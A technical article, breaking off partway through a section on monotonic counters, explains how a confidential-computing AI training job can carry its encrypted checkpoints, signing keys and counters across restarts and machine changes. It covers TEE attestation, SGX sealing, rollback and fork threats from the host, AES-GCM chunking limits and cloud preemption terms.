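# Carrying sealed training state and signing keys across restarts in confidential computing

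## What has to survive when a confidential training job changes machines?

Confidential computing runs programs inside hardware-protected environments so that the owner of a computer cannot read or alter what a customer's program is doing on it. A company that trains an AI model on rented servers can use it to keep the model's weights and training data from the cloud operator, and to give outsiders signed evidence of which program did the training. Large training runs last for weeks or months and seldom stay on one set of machines, because operators preempt jobs (stop them to free the hardware for other work), components fail, and software needs patches. A segment is an uninterrupted stretch of training on a fixed set of machines.

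Between two segments, the job exists only as files on storage that the operator controls, and the keys that decrypt and sign them. Ordinary jobs routinely restart from such files. Restarting a confidential job is harder because confidential hardware deliberately ties several of its keys to one machine.

### What the hardware protects, and against whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent the host's operator and operating system from reading or altering its memory. An enclave is a TEE that protects part of one application, as in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A confidential virtual machine (VM) is a TEE that protects a whole VM, including its operating system, as in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. The choice affects the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the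 protection to hold. An enclave's TCB is the processor plus the enclave's own code. A confidential VM's TCB is the processor plus everything that runs inside the VM, including a full operating system kernel.

The adversary in all these designs is the host. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a server) can read and write host memory, can pause, snapshot or migrate the guest, and can control every device the guest talks to. With SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can read the guest's memory only as ciphertext, and the guest can detect tampering with that memory. SEV-SNP does not protect against side channels, bugs in the guest's own software or invasive physical attacks, and researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks on current trusted execution environments (TEEs).

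A TEE's protection does not cover availability either, which matters a great deal for a long training job. The host, which the TEE is meant to guard against, can terminate a guest at any moment and supplies the disk from which the replacement will read. It therefore controls when a segment ends and which files the next segment receives.

Training at scale also needs GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs needs a confidential VM to hold the code and data before they go to the GPU. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, with encrypted links between the processor and GPUs and among the GPUs. Training performance was about 10 to 13% lower than on the same server with the protection off.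 A confidential training job of late 2026 therefore most plausibly runs in a confidential VM. SGX still deserves attention, partly because Intel keeps it on server processors after dropping it from desktop ones, and partly because its rules for keys show the problem most clearly.

### Measurement, attestation and the user-data field

Nobody should send a secret to a TEE without knowing what runs inside it. The hardware supplies a measurement for this, a cryptographic hash of the code and initial state that the host loaded. On SEV-SNP a dedicated security processor builds the hash one memory page at a time:

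D(i+1) = SHA-384( D(i), SHA-384(page i), address, page type, permissions )

Each step includes the previous digest D(i) in its hash, so changing one byte, an address or the loading order changes the final value. SGX computes a comparable SHA-256 digest called MRENCLAVE. Both digests cover only what the host loaded at launch. They exclude files that the guest opens after booting, and a checkpoint is normally one of those files, so a job that resumes from step 50,000 can have the same measurement as one that starts from random weights.

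Attestation turns the measurement into evidence for someone far away. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the firmware versions of the platform, and a short field that the software inside the TEE may fill with anything. AMD calls this field REPORT_DATA and allows 64 bytes. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, described its main use when Intel introduced SGX, and the pattern has hardly changed since:

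1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The code inside the TEE generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory.
3. It hashes the public key together with the nonce, puts the hash into the user-data field and requests an attestation.
4. The hardware signs the whole statement with its attestation key.
5. The verifier follows the signature up to the manufacturer's root certificate, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and recomputes the hash.
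6. It encrypts a secret to the public key.

The nonce rules out an old attestation, and the hash stops the host from substituting its own public key. Every method of getting old keys to a new machine uses some version of this exchange. But the attestation describes the software at launch, so it does not show whether an attacker has broken in since. It also does not show how many instances are running. Intel's *SGX Developer Guide* (October 2023 release) warns that the automatic fields of the report cannot distinguish two running instances of the same enclave.

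### Why sealed data does not open on another machine

An enclave's memory is lost when the application closes or the machine shuts down. SGX offers sealing as the remedy: the enclave encrypts data under a key that only a given TEE identity, on a given machine, can derive. Schematically,

sealing key = KDF( processor secret, identity, security version, other settings )

where KDF is a key-derivation function, which returns the same key for the same inputs and an unrelated key if any input changes. In practice the procedure runs as follows.

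1. The enclave fills in a key request. It names the kind of identity to use, a security version number (a number that rises when the developer fixes a security flaw), and a random key identifier.
2. It calls the instruction EGETKEY. The processor takes the enclave's identity from its own registers, so an enclave cannot obtain a key by claiming to be a different program, and it combines that identity with the secret.
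3. The enclave encrypts its data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also reveals any later modification, and erases the sealing key from memory.
4. It writes the ciphertext and the key request to ordinary disk.
5. After a restart, a new instance reads the request, calls EGETKEY again, obtains the same key and decrypts.

The developer can tie the sealing key to either of two identities. With MRENCLAVE, only an identical build of the enclave can derive the key, so after even a one-line patch the enclave can't unseal its earlier data. With MRSIGNER, a hash of the enclave signer's public key, any enclave with the same signer and product number can derive it. The version number lets newer software derive the keys of older versions, but not the reverse.

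With either choice, the sealing key still depends on the processor's secret. If an operator copies the sealed file to another server and starts the same enclave there, the code, signer and request all match, but the secret differs, so EGETKEY returns an unrelated key and decryption fails. Intel (2016) states that the company does not know one of the fuse keys used in the derivation, so it cannot recover the data either. Intel's developer guide advises using a back-end server to check both enclaves and arrange a key exchange between them. It warns against exporting the sealing key itself, because that would expose everything the enclave had sealed under it.

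On servers with several processor packages, sealed data is bound to the whole platform rather than to one processor, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*. The packages generate common platform keys, and each package stores its own copy, encrypted under its private hardware key. An enclave can then run on any socket and get the same key from EGETKEY, and the data remains readable if one package fails. A package moved to another server must not keep using the first server's keys. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, part of its current documentation, describes the same arrangement. Sealed data can also become unreadable on the same machine. Anati and colleagues describe a value called OwnerEpoch, which the platform's owner can change before passing the machine on, and changing it changes every sealing key at once.

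Not all confidential VMs have an equivalent. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, undated documentation from a project that runs TDX guests, says that TDX 1.5 lacks native sealing and lists a sealing function as coming in TDX 2.0. Cocoon's workaround is an SGX enclave on the host that derives keys from the guest's attestation. These keys survive a reboot, but only on the same hardware.

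### What the job holds

A sensible job encrypts its terabytes of training state under a checkpoint key instead of sealing them directly, which leaves one small key to manage. The table groups what a job holds by what should happen to it when the job changes machines.

| Item | At a change of machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and optimizer state | Move, as ciphertext | Training cannot continue properly without them |
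| Step count, data position, random-number state | Move, inside the checkpoint | They fix where the run stands |
| Low-precision working copies of the weights | Recreate | The job computes them from the full-precision weights |
| Checkpoint key | Move | Without it the checkpoint is noise |
| Run signing key | Move, or hand over to a successor key | Outsiders recognise the run by it |
| Sealing key | Stays behind | Only the old platform can derive it |
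| Hardware attestation key | Stays behind | It identifies a platform or a cloud provider |
| Memory-encryption key of the VM | Recreate | The hardware makes a new one for each launch |
| CPU-GPU session keys | Recreate | Each start negotiates new ones |
| Hardware monotonic counter | Stays behind; its job needs a new home | The old machine's firmware maintains it |

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) itemises the training state in a checkpoint of about 1,863 GB. One third is the weights at full precision. Nearly all the rest is the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for every parameter. The counters, the position in the training data, the random-number state and the configuration together take up well under a tenth of a gigabyte.

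The optimizer state should survive the move, even though dropping it would save space. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without it. The data position and random-number state are small, but they matter too. A job that loses its data position will repeat or skip examples, and one that loses its random-number state will diverge from the course it would have taken, which is a problem if an auditor later wants to recompute part of the run. The layout of the old cluster does not need to survive. Olmo-core's checkpoints, for example, do not depend on which GPU held which part of the model.

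A checkpoint needs integrity protection as well as secrecy. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, saves in the Pickle format by default, and loading a Pickle file can execute code contained in it, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) points out. A confidential job that loaded such a file before checking its integrity would give the host a way to run its own code inside the TEE. Attestation would still pass, because the measurement was complete before the file arrived.

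A confidential training job doesn't need to keep its CPU-GPU session keys when it changes machines. These keys protect data in transit for the length of a session. Gu and colleagues traced how the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM and a processor on the GPU use the standard SPDM protocol to agree on a master secret, then derive from it separate keys for each channel and direction. On an H100, 32 of these keys are for the engines that copy data. A new machine negotiates its own keys, and no stored file depends on the old ones.

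Monotonic counters are more troublesome. They can only increase, so a TEE that writes the counter's value into each saved state can later recognise old data. In *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) describe up to 256 counters per SGX enclave, which, like sealing keys, are specific to the physical machine. They demonstrate attacks that become possible when the data moves without the counter. The problem of moving counters had become partly moot by January 2026, because hardware counters for SGX were not available in the cloud, according to Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*.

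### The run signing key is not the hardware attestation key

Both keys produce signatures about the job, but the hardware attestation key signs only attestations, not checkpoints. On AMD it is usually the VCEK, which the chip derives from its fused secrets and firmware versions, so a firmware update changes the key. A cloud provider that does not want to reveal which chip served a customer can instead use a provider-level key, the VLEK. Johnson and colleagues describe two separate root keys in Intel's hardware, one for provisioning attestation, of which Intel holds a copy, and another for sealing. Every GPU also has an attestation key.

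None of these keys identifies a training run, because one chip may attest hundreds of unrelated jobs during its life and a long run may collect attestations from hundreds of chips. It is therefore normal for the attestation key to change between segments, and an unchanged key does not prove continuity. Making the key portable would not help, because anyone who could export it could forge attestations for any software. Asad and colleagues report that researchers made such forgery possible by extracting the underlying seed from first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

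The run signing key is an ordinary software key that the training job generates inside the TEE and uses to sign checkpoints and records. In each segment, the job ties this key to the hardware by putting a hash of the public key in the user-data field of a fresh attestation, which the local machine signs with its own key. This shows that the attested code committed to the public key. Whether the code holds the private key depends on what the measured program does, so a careful verifier will also ask for a fresh signature from the run key. Authenticating keys between successive segments is a separate, harder problem.

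### Rollback and fork

In a rollback, the host gives a restarted TEE an older saved state, and the TEE accepts it as the current one. Decryption and the integrity check both succeed because the old state is genuine.

In a fork, two copies of one TEE run from the same saved state, and neither has a built-in way to detect the other. Both hold the same keys, so both produce valid signatures for histories that contradict each other.

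Terms vary between papers. Briongos and colleagues use "forking" for both attacks and "cloning" for running two copies. *The Forking Way* (2024) models a TEE that computes each new state from the previous state and an input, so s1 = f(s0, i1) and s2 = f(s1, i2). If the host restarts the TEE with s0 after the TEE has saved s1, and then supplies i2, the result is f(s0, i2), and the effect of i1 is lost. If the host instead starts a second copy, it can send i1 to one copy and i2 to the other.

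Someone who can roll back a training run can repeat part of it with different batches of data or different randomness and keep whichever result they prefer, with valid signatures on both. This may be the cloud operator, or the developer if the signatures are meant to convince a regulator. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that even a host limited to one instance at a time can alternate between copies of a program by swapping their states.

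A monotonic counter does not by itself prevent cloning. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 open to cloning, including three that already used monotonic counters and were safe against rollback. They also note that binding sealed state to one machine gives some protection, because a clone on another host cannot open it. A job with portable keys loses that protection and needs another defense against clones on other hosts.

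### Three segments

Consider a run that uses one eight-GPU server per segment. Real runs use many more, but the keys behave the same way.

Segment A runs on server 1 from the start to step 40,000, when the operator gives notice that it needs the machine. In this orderly hand-off, server 1 still responds and its TEE still has every key in memory, so server 1 can save a final checkpoint, verify the attestation of server 2, encrypt the checkpoint key and the run signing key to server 2's fresh public key, sign a record of where it stopped, and erase its own copies.

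Segment B continues on server 2, saves a checkpoint at step 52,000, and crashes at step 52,700 when a power supply fails. The crash loses the last 700 steps and every key that existed only in the server's memory. Anything the job sealed there can be opened only if that same server comes back. Server 2 can no longer verify a successor or sign a final record, so everything the recovery needs must have been put in place before the crash. The newest checkpoint may also be incomplete, because with asynchronous saving, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* describes it, training resumes once the state is in main memory, and the write to storage finishes in the background. From outside, a dead server looks the same as one that the host has cut off from the network, so a replacement may start while segment B is still training.

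Segment C starts on server 3 from step 52,000, with a patched version of the training software. Its measurement differs from that of A and B, so any rule that releases keys only to the old measurement will deny them to C. Data sealed to MRENCLAVE would have been unreadable to the patched software even on server 2. An outsider sees a new machine, a new measurement, a new hardware attestation key and no final message from segment B. The operator's storage still holds genuine checkpoints from both step 40,000 and step 52,000, and the operator chooses which one to serve.

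## How does a confidential GPU training job stop and resume?

A confidential GPU training job stops by writing its own state to encrypted files, and resumes when a newly started confidential VM decrypts and loads them. Ordinary cloud jobs have more convenient options. The cloud can often move a running VM to another server (live migration), and NVIDIA has a tool that freezes a GPU program and resumes it later. NVIDIA has told users that its confidential mode allows neither, and the large clouds' current documentation also says that live migration is not supported.

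### Why the job restarts instead of moving

Live migration copies a running VM's memory to a second server, pauses the VM briefly, and resumes it there. CUDA checkpointing works on a single program. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool copies the program's GPU memory into host memory and releases the GPU, so that other software can save the whole process to disk. With an application checkpoint, the training program itself writes its state to files in its own format.

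In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user reported that CUDA checkpointing failed with the error "operation not supported". A respondent confirmed that confidential mode supports neither this kind of checkpointing nor live migration, and said NVIDIA would treat checkpointing as a feature request and was investigating live migration. The respondent was concerned that a malicious infrastructure owner could migrate a customer's data to a machine of the owner's choosing.

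That worry explains caution, but it does not rule out migration. An operator can copy an application checkpoint to any machine, and the checkpoint stays secret because the operator lacks the key. Live migration could be safe on the same terms if the source released its memory only to a destination that passed attestation. For GPUs, this would need a way to export one GPU's protected memory, in encrypted form, to another GPU whose identity and mode have been checked. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's overview of its confidential products covers the new Rubin generation of GPUs but mentions neither checkpointing nor migration.

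Even if NVIDIA lifted these limits, application checkpoints would still have an advantage, because patched training software can read a checkpoint file that an earlier version wrote. A frozen process carries its old code along with its data, so segment C in the example above, which starts with a patched program, could not have begun from a frozen copy of segment B.

A confidential server loses the connection between its CPU and GPU more easily than an ordinary server does. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that the driver normally tears down its state when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this destroys the shared secret and the session keys that the driver and the GPU agreed on at startup. The GPU then accepts no new session until a function-level reset, which restarts that one device and scrubs its memory. NVIDIA recommends turning on persistence mode,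 in which a small background process holds a reference to the GPU so that the driver never exits.

Persistence mode matters most when the training program crashes but the VM survives. If the mode is on, the customer can restart the program in the same VM and over the same session. If it is off, the GPU can become unusable when the last program using it exits, and stay that way until someone resets it. Either way, the program loses its GPU memory and has to load a checkpoint. Google's setup instructions for confidential GPU VMs include a step to enable persistence mode, which the customer could forget.

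A confidential VM cannot always be rebooted from inside. As of May 2026, customers of Verda, a cloud provider that rents out confidential GPU machines, had to shut the VM down and start it again from the provider's console, and the hardware measured each boot afresh. According to Red Hat, version 11.0 of QEMU, an open-source program that runs VMs on Linux, can reset SEV-SNP and TDX guests by repeating the operations that initialised them. Such a reset creates a new guest context on the same host without the customer having to use the console, but it does not preserve the training state in memory.

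### Session keys wear out

Some confidential jobs must restart even when no machine fails and no operator wants the hardware back, because they reach the usage limit of the key that encrypts data between the CPU and GPU. This link uses AES-GCM, which needs a different nonce (NVIDIA calls it an IV) for each encryption under the same key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker who sees both ciphertexts learns the XOR of the two plaintexts and may be able to forge messages. Each key can therefore encrypt only a limited number of messages, and long training jobs send a lot of data over this link.

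When NVIDIA released confidential mode for its Hopper GPUs in February 2024, it guaranteed confidentiality only up to the limits of the US standard for AES-GCM (NVIDIA, 2024). Beyond those limits, the customer had to restart the VM because the software could not replace a session key while the VM was running. Each of the GPU's virtual copy engines also numbers its transfers with a deterministic 96-bit IV. NVIDIA warned that when these numbers run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which protects the data but stops the job.

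By August 2025 the restriction had narrowed. NVIDIA (2025) lists key rotation as missing for Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU mode and for Protected PCIe, the mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential VM. For the crash caused by exhausted IVs, NVIDIA recommends frequent key rotation "in supported modes" and a VM restart otherwise. This advice and the list of exceptions imply that a single Hopper GPU can now change its keys without a restart.

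Later releases have changed which hardware a training job can use. In August 2025, a confidential VM could have only one Blackwell GPU. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported working systems with eight B200 GPUs and encrypted links between them, using driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software, current in May 2026, list multi-GPU B200 setups as officially supported, provided that all the GPUs are assigned to a single confidential VM. In July 2026, NVIDIA described the same support, for up to eight GPUs, on the newer B300. The table shows support by GPU generation.

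| GPU and mode | GPUs that one confidential environment can span | Traffic between GPUs | Key rotation without a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None | Implied, August 2025 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | No, August 2025 |
| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | None | No, August 2025 |
| Blackwell B200, multiple GPUs | 8 | Encrypted | Not stated, May 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Protected | Not stated, December 2026 |

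The entry for multi-GPU Blackwell matters most for training, but NVIDIA's container notes do not specify it. There are newer drivers than the August 2025 one, including an April 2026 driver accompanied by NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026), so anyone planning a long run should check the rotation limit for the exact driver. NVIDIA's confidential-mode notes also give no figure in hours or terabytes for when a restart is due, and refer customers to research on the effects of heavy AES key use.

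A forced restart ends the segment, even if the job returns to the same server a few minutes later, and the job needs a fresh attestation before it can recover its secrets. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of its guidance for operators, treats VM restarts and GPU resets as routine and requires that a key service release keys only after attestation succeeds. If the key service is down, or the reference data for checking the attestation has expired, the workload must stay stopped. A job can therefore fail to resume even with a healthy replacement machine and an intact checkpoint.

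The Rubin generation also adds what NVIDIA calls Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI company controls a dedicated server down to its host software. In November 2026, NVIDIA described the infrastructure owner as outside the trust boundary and the tenant's own host software and administrators as inside it. This suits a company that wants to hide its weights from a data-center operator. For a regulator who doubts the company, it is weaker evidence than a confidential VM on a host the company doesn't run.

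### What the clouds offer, and how much warning they give

Google and Microsoft both rent out confidential VMs with GPUs, but each VM has only one GPU. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* (as of October 2026) and *Supported configurations* (as of September), and on Microsoft's description of its confidential H100 machine (as of June). Spot VMs are spare capacity that the provider sells at a discount and can take back at any time. Flex-start VMs run for a period that the customer sets in advance.

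| | Google A3 High | Google G4 | Azure NCCads H100 v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 NVL, 94 GB |
| CPU protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Terms | Spot or flex-start | On-demand, spot, flex-start, reservations | Standard; spot rules do not exclude it |
| Live migration | No | No | No |
| Clusters of several VMs | No | No | Not stated |

The Azure entry for live migration is older than the rest, dating from July 2025, when Microsoft marked live migration and memory-preserving updates as unsupported for this machine. In March 2026, its family was still the only one on Microsoft's list of confidential GPU machines. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* excludes only the B-series and promotional sizes from spot terms. Google's G4 machines use plain SEV, an older form of AMD's protection that lacks the memory-integrity checks of SEV-SNP.

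Google migrates some confidential VMs while they run. According to Google Cloud's release notes, live migration became generally available on 7 April 2026 for C3D machines with AMD SEV, but those machines have no GPUs. For GPU machines, Google's instructions set the maintenance policy to terminate the VM instead.

These offers are too small for training a large model. A 94 GB GPU would be full at about 6.7 billion parameters if each needs 14 bytes of state, before counting gradients and intermediate results. A customer also cannot combine Google's confidential GPU VMs into a cluster. The offers suit fine-tuning and experiments. A confidential run on eight or more GPUs needs a specialist provider or dedicated servers.

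How much warning a job gets depends on the terms of the rental. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*, as of August 2026, describes the following sequence:

1. Google sets a "preempted" flag in the VM's metadata, which the job can watch.
2. By default it starts the shutdown at once. A customer can instead choose 120 seconds of notice, a feature still in preview.
3. The VM receives a shutdown signal and has up to 30 seconds to finish, on a best-effort basis.
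4. Google cuts the power and then stops or deletes the VM, depending on the customer's setting.

Google's ordinary on-demand GPU VMs get an hour's notice before they are stopped, but of its two confidential GPU machines, only the G4 is available on demand. A flex-start VM ends at a known time, at most seven days after it starts, so a sixty-day run would have at least nine segments. Google's sample template deletes the VM and its boot disk at that time, so the checkpoint has to be stored elsewhere by then. Microsoft said in August 2026 that an Azure spot VM gets 30 seconds' notice if the customer has subscribed to scheduled events.

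Thirty seconds is too short to save a large training state. Azure's confidential GPU machine can write to remote disks at up to 3,000 MB per second, or 90 GB in that time. At that rate, saving a full 94 GB of GPU memory would take about 31 seconds. Saving a 980 GB training state in 30 seconds would require a sustained 33 GB per second, or 6.5 GB per second with Google's longest spot warning of 150 seconds.

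A job on a spot instance should therefore save at regular intervals and use the warning period only for small tasks. It can sign its final record or pass a key to a successor that is already running, since both involve only kilobytes of data. It should not depend on doing either, because the untrusted host sends the warning and may fail to do so.

### How to encrypt a checkpoint

NVIDIA's appendix covers restarts and key release but doesn't specify a format for training checkpoints, so the developer has to choose one. The design below combines standard cryptographic techniques and is not any vendor's specification.

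The training job uses two kinds of key to protect its checkpoints. A data key encrypts the contents of one checkpoint. A longer-lived wrapping key encrypts only data keys, and the job stores each wrapped data key beside the checkpoint it opens. A replacement machine needs only the wrapping key, or a key service that checks the machine's attestation and then unwraps the data key for it. Replacing the wrapping key takes little computation. For a thousand stored checkpoints of 980 GB each, the job re-encrypts a thousand 32-byte keys instead of 980 TB of training state.

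To save a checkpoint, the job does the following:

1. It copies the state from each GPU into the memory of the confidential VM. The session keys protect the data on the way.
2. It generates a new random data key and cuts each GPU's part of the state, called a shard, into chunks of fixed size.
3. It encrypts each chunk separately, with its own nonce and with metadata that says where the chunk belongs.
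4. It writes the encrypted chunks to storage and computes a SHA-256 hash of each.
5. It wraps the data key.
6. It writes a manifest, a small file that lists the run, the step, the wrapped data key and the hash of every chunk in order, and signs it with the run signing key.

In symbols, step 3 for chunk i is

(ciphertext i, tag i) = AES-GCM( data key, nonce i, chunk i, metadata i )

metadata i = (run, step, shard, i, number of chunks)

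AES-GCM leaves the metadata readable but includes it when computing the tag, a 16-byte check value. Decryption fails if even one bit of the ciphertext or metadata has changed.

The metadata and the manifest protect against different attacks. Suppose the run in the earlier example had used one data key throughout and no metadata, and the operator's storage holds checkpoints from steps 40,000 and 52,000. The operator could replace chunk 7,000 of the newer checkpoint with chunk 7,000 of the older one, and it would decrypt correctly. Training would then resume from a mixture of the two checkpoints, a state the model was never in at any step. Either a step number in the metadata or a separate data key for each checkpoint prevents this. The shard and chunk numbers stop the operator from reordering chunks within a checkpoint.

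Metadata alone may still not identify a checkpoint uniquely. If a job saves at step 54,000, crashes, resumes from 52,000 and reaches 54,000 again, it produces two checkpoints with the same run, step, shard and chunk numbers. Their contents may differ slightly, because GPU arithmetic is not always reproducible. If both saves use the same data key, the operator could mix their chunks without causing a decryption error. Checking the chunks against the manifest, which lists the hashes from one save, reveals any that are mixed or missing. The job writes the manifest last, so a checkpoint interrupted by a crash has no valid manifest, and the next segment can ignore it.

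To resume, the new VM checks the manifest's signature against the run's public key, obtains the data key, and compares each chunk's hash with the list. It then decrypts each chunk using the metadata it expects, rather than the metadata the storage supplies. It passes the contents to the training framework only after verifying the authentication tag, because loading a Pickle file can run code. A valid manifest proves that the checkpoint is complete and genuine, but it does not prevent a rollback, since an old checkpoint also has a valid manifest.

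According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, confidential mode supports neither GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, nor the function that registers existing host memory for fast GPU transfers. A checkpoint library that relies on either will need changes. Without GPUDirect RDMA, all training state passes through the CPU. Each byte of a checkpoint is encrypted twice, once under the session key for the trip from the GPU and once under the data key for storage. Frequent saves therefore use up the session keys faster, which matters in the modes that cannot rotate them.

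### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion parameters would have 980 GB of training state at 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a low-precision working copy of the weight, 4 for the full-precision weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. Leaving out the working copy, which the job can recompute, would reduce the total to 840 GB.

AES-GCM cannot encrypt this as a single message. It numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter and reserves two of the values, so the longest message is

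(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

or just under 64 GiB. One shard per GPU does not solve the problem on an eight-GPU server, because each shard would be 122.5 GB. The job has to use chunks, and small ones have practical benefits too. Several processor cores can encrypt them in parallel, and the new machine can check and load one chunk at a time without holding a huge unverified file in memory.

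The second limit is on the number of messages. In *SP 800-38D* (2007), NIST, the US standards institute, allows at most 2^32 encryptions under one key when the nonces are random. With n random 96-bit nonces, the chance that any two match is about n²/2^97. At n = 2^32, this is 2^−33, or roughly one in 8.6 billion.

With chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes), a checkpoint of 980 GB has 14,604 chunks. One key can then encrypt

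2^32 / 14,604 ≈ 294,095 checkpoints

That would last about five and a half years at one checkpoint every ten minutes. The result depends heavily on chunk size, as the table shows. The last column counts a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each chunk.

| Chunk size | Chunks per checkpoint | Checkpoints per key | Added data per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 239,257,813 | 17 | 6.7 GB |
| 1 MiB | 934,601 | 4,595 | 26 MB |
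| 64 MiB | 14,604 | 294,095 | 0.4 MB |
| 1 GiB | 913 | 4,704,235 | 0.03 MB |

A developer used to disk encryption might naturally encrypt in 4 KiB pages, but would then reach the limit of 2^32 encryptions per key after 17 checkpoints. With 64 MiB units, the limit is not a practical problem, and the list of hashes in the manifest takes up less than half a megabyte. If each checkpoint gets a new data key, that key is used for only 14,604 encryptions, and the limit matters only for the wrapping key, which encrypts one small item per checkpoint.

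A resumed job can repeat nonces if it generates them from a random-number generator whose state it restores from the checkpoint. A second attempt from the same checkpoint could then use the same nonces for different data, which is unsafe with AES-GCM. A simple counter stored in the checkpoint has the same flaw, because restoring the checkpoint also resets the counter to its earlier value. Nonces and data keys should come from the processor's or operating system's source of fresh randomness. A new data key for each save gives further protection, because two copies of a job that start from the same checkpoint will then encrypt their later saves under different keys.

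### Plinius, an early system that saved at every iteration

Researchers combined encrypted training state with crash recovery before confidential GPUs existed. In *Plinius*, Yuhala, Felber and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on the CPU inside SGX enclaves. They saved the training state in persistent memory, which retains its contents without power and is much faster than a solid-state drive (SSD).

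After each training iteration, the enclave encrypted the model's parameters and updated a mirror copy in persistent memory. The update was a transaction, so a crash partway through left an earlier consistent version intact. After a restart, the enclave decrypted the mirror copy and continued from the last complete iteration. The encrypted training data was also in persistent memory, so the restarted job didn't have to reload it from disk.

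On real persistent memory, Plinius saved models 3.2 times as fast as checkpointing to an SSD and restored them 3.7 times as fast. The server with that memory ran SGX only in simulation mode, so these figures are better evidence about the storage than about a complete protected system. The researchers also killed a training job at nine random moments. It recovered each time, and its loss curve stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run. In another test, they replayed price records for Amazon's spot machines and stopped the job whenever the market price rose above a chosen bid.

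The spot test shows that the job could tolerate frequent interruptions, but it doesn't test the harder problem of resuming on a different server. The job restarted on the machine that held its persistent memory. A customer who loses a spot machine usually gets a different server, and the memory modules with the saved model stay in the old one. Copying the encrypted model to network storage would make it available to the new server, but only the original machine could unseal the encryption key.

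Intel announced in 2022 that it would wind down Optane, the product line that included its persistent memory. Saving after every iteration would also be a poor fit for the 980 GB example. With an iteration every ten seconds, the job would have to write 98 GB per second, and a single data key with 64 MiB chunks would reach its limit after 34 days. Large jobs save less often and lose the steps since the last checkpoint if they crash.

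## How can an enclave hand its sealed data and counters to another machine?

Plinius could restart a training job only on the machine where it had stopped, because no other processor could derive its sealing key. An enclave can move to another machine only while the old one still works. It unseals its data on the old machine, attests a copy of itself on the new one, and sends the data to that copy. Keys and data are fairly easy to move this way, but a monotonic counter is harder. Copying its value leaves the original counter in place, and an attacker can use the original to run a second copy of the enclave.

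Researchers have worked on moving sealed data and counters between SGX machines since 2016. Few of their systems would suit a GPU job unmodified, because the training would run in a confidential VM rather than an enclave. But a small enclave could hold the job's checkpoint key and run signing key, and moving any TEE between machines raises much the same question of which machine must act first.

### Copying a running enclave

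Park and colleagues made the first proposal in 2016, and it required a new processor instruction. As Alder and colleagues describe it, two SGX machines would use the instruction to agree on a migration key, then encrypt the enclave's memory under that key for transfer. The enclave's software would not need to change, but nobody could test the idea on existing processors because they lacked the instruction. In *CTR*, Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022) mention a follow-up that used an SGX emulator.

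In 2017, Gu, Hua and colleagues, in *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*, managed without new hardware. Only code inside an enclave can read its memory, so they added a library that runs an extra "control thread" there. A move has four steps:

1. The control thread waits until the other threads have stopped changing memory. It then hashes the memory and encrypts it, together with the hash, under a random migration key.
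2. The destination machine starts a fresh enclave from the same program file.
3. The source's control thread attests the new enclave, sends it the migration key over a secure channel, and destroys its own enclave.
4. The new enclave decrypts the memory, puts it in place and continues from the same point.

The first step needs care because the hostile operating system decides which threads run. Suppose a thread is moving 5,000 from account A to account B, and the operating system falsely reports that it has paused the thread. The control thread may then copy A before the transfer and B after it, so the saved state counts the 5,000 twice and contains 10,000. To prevent this, each thread checks a flag inside the enclave and enters a loop that changes no memory. The control thread starts copying only when every other thread is in the loop or not running. A training job that saved its weights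 in the middle of an optimizer update would have a similar problem.

For a VM with 64 enclaves, the method increased migration time by 4.7% and added 3 milliseconds of downtime. It moves only memory, so sealed files remain tied to the old machine and the counters are not transferred.

### What an attacker gains when the counters stay behind

On one machine, an enclave can raise a counter by one at each save and detect a rollback by checking that the version number in its saved state matches the counter. Alder and colleagues describe two attacks that become possible when the enclave moves to another machine without its counter.

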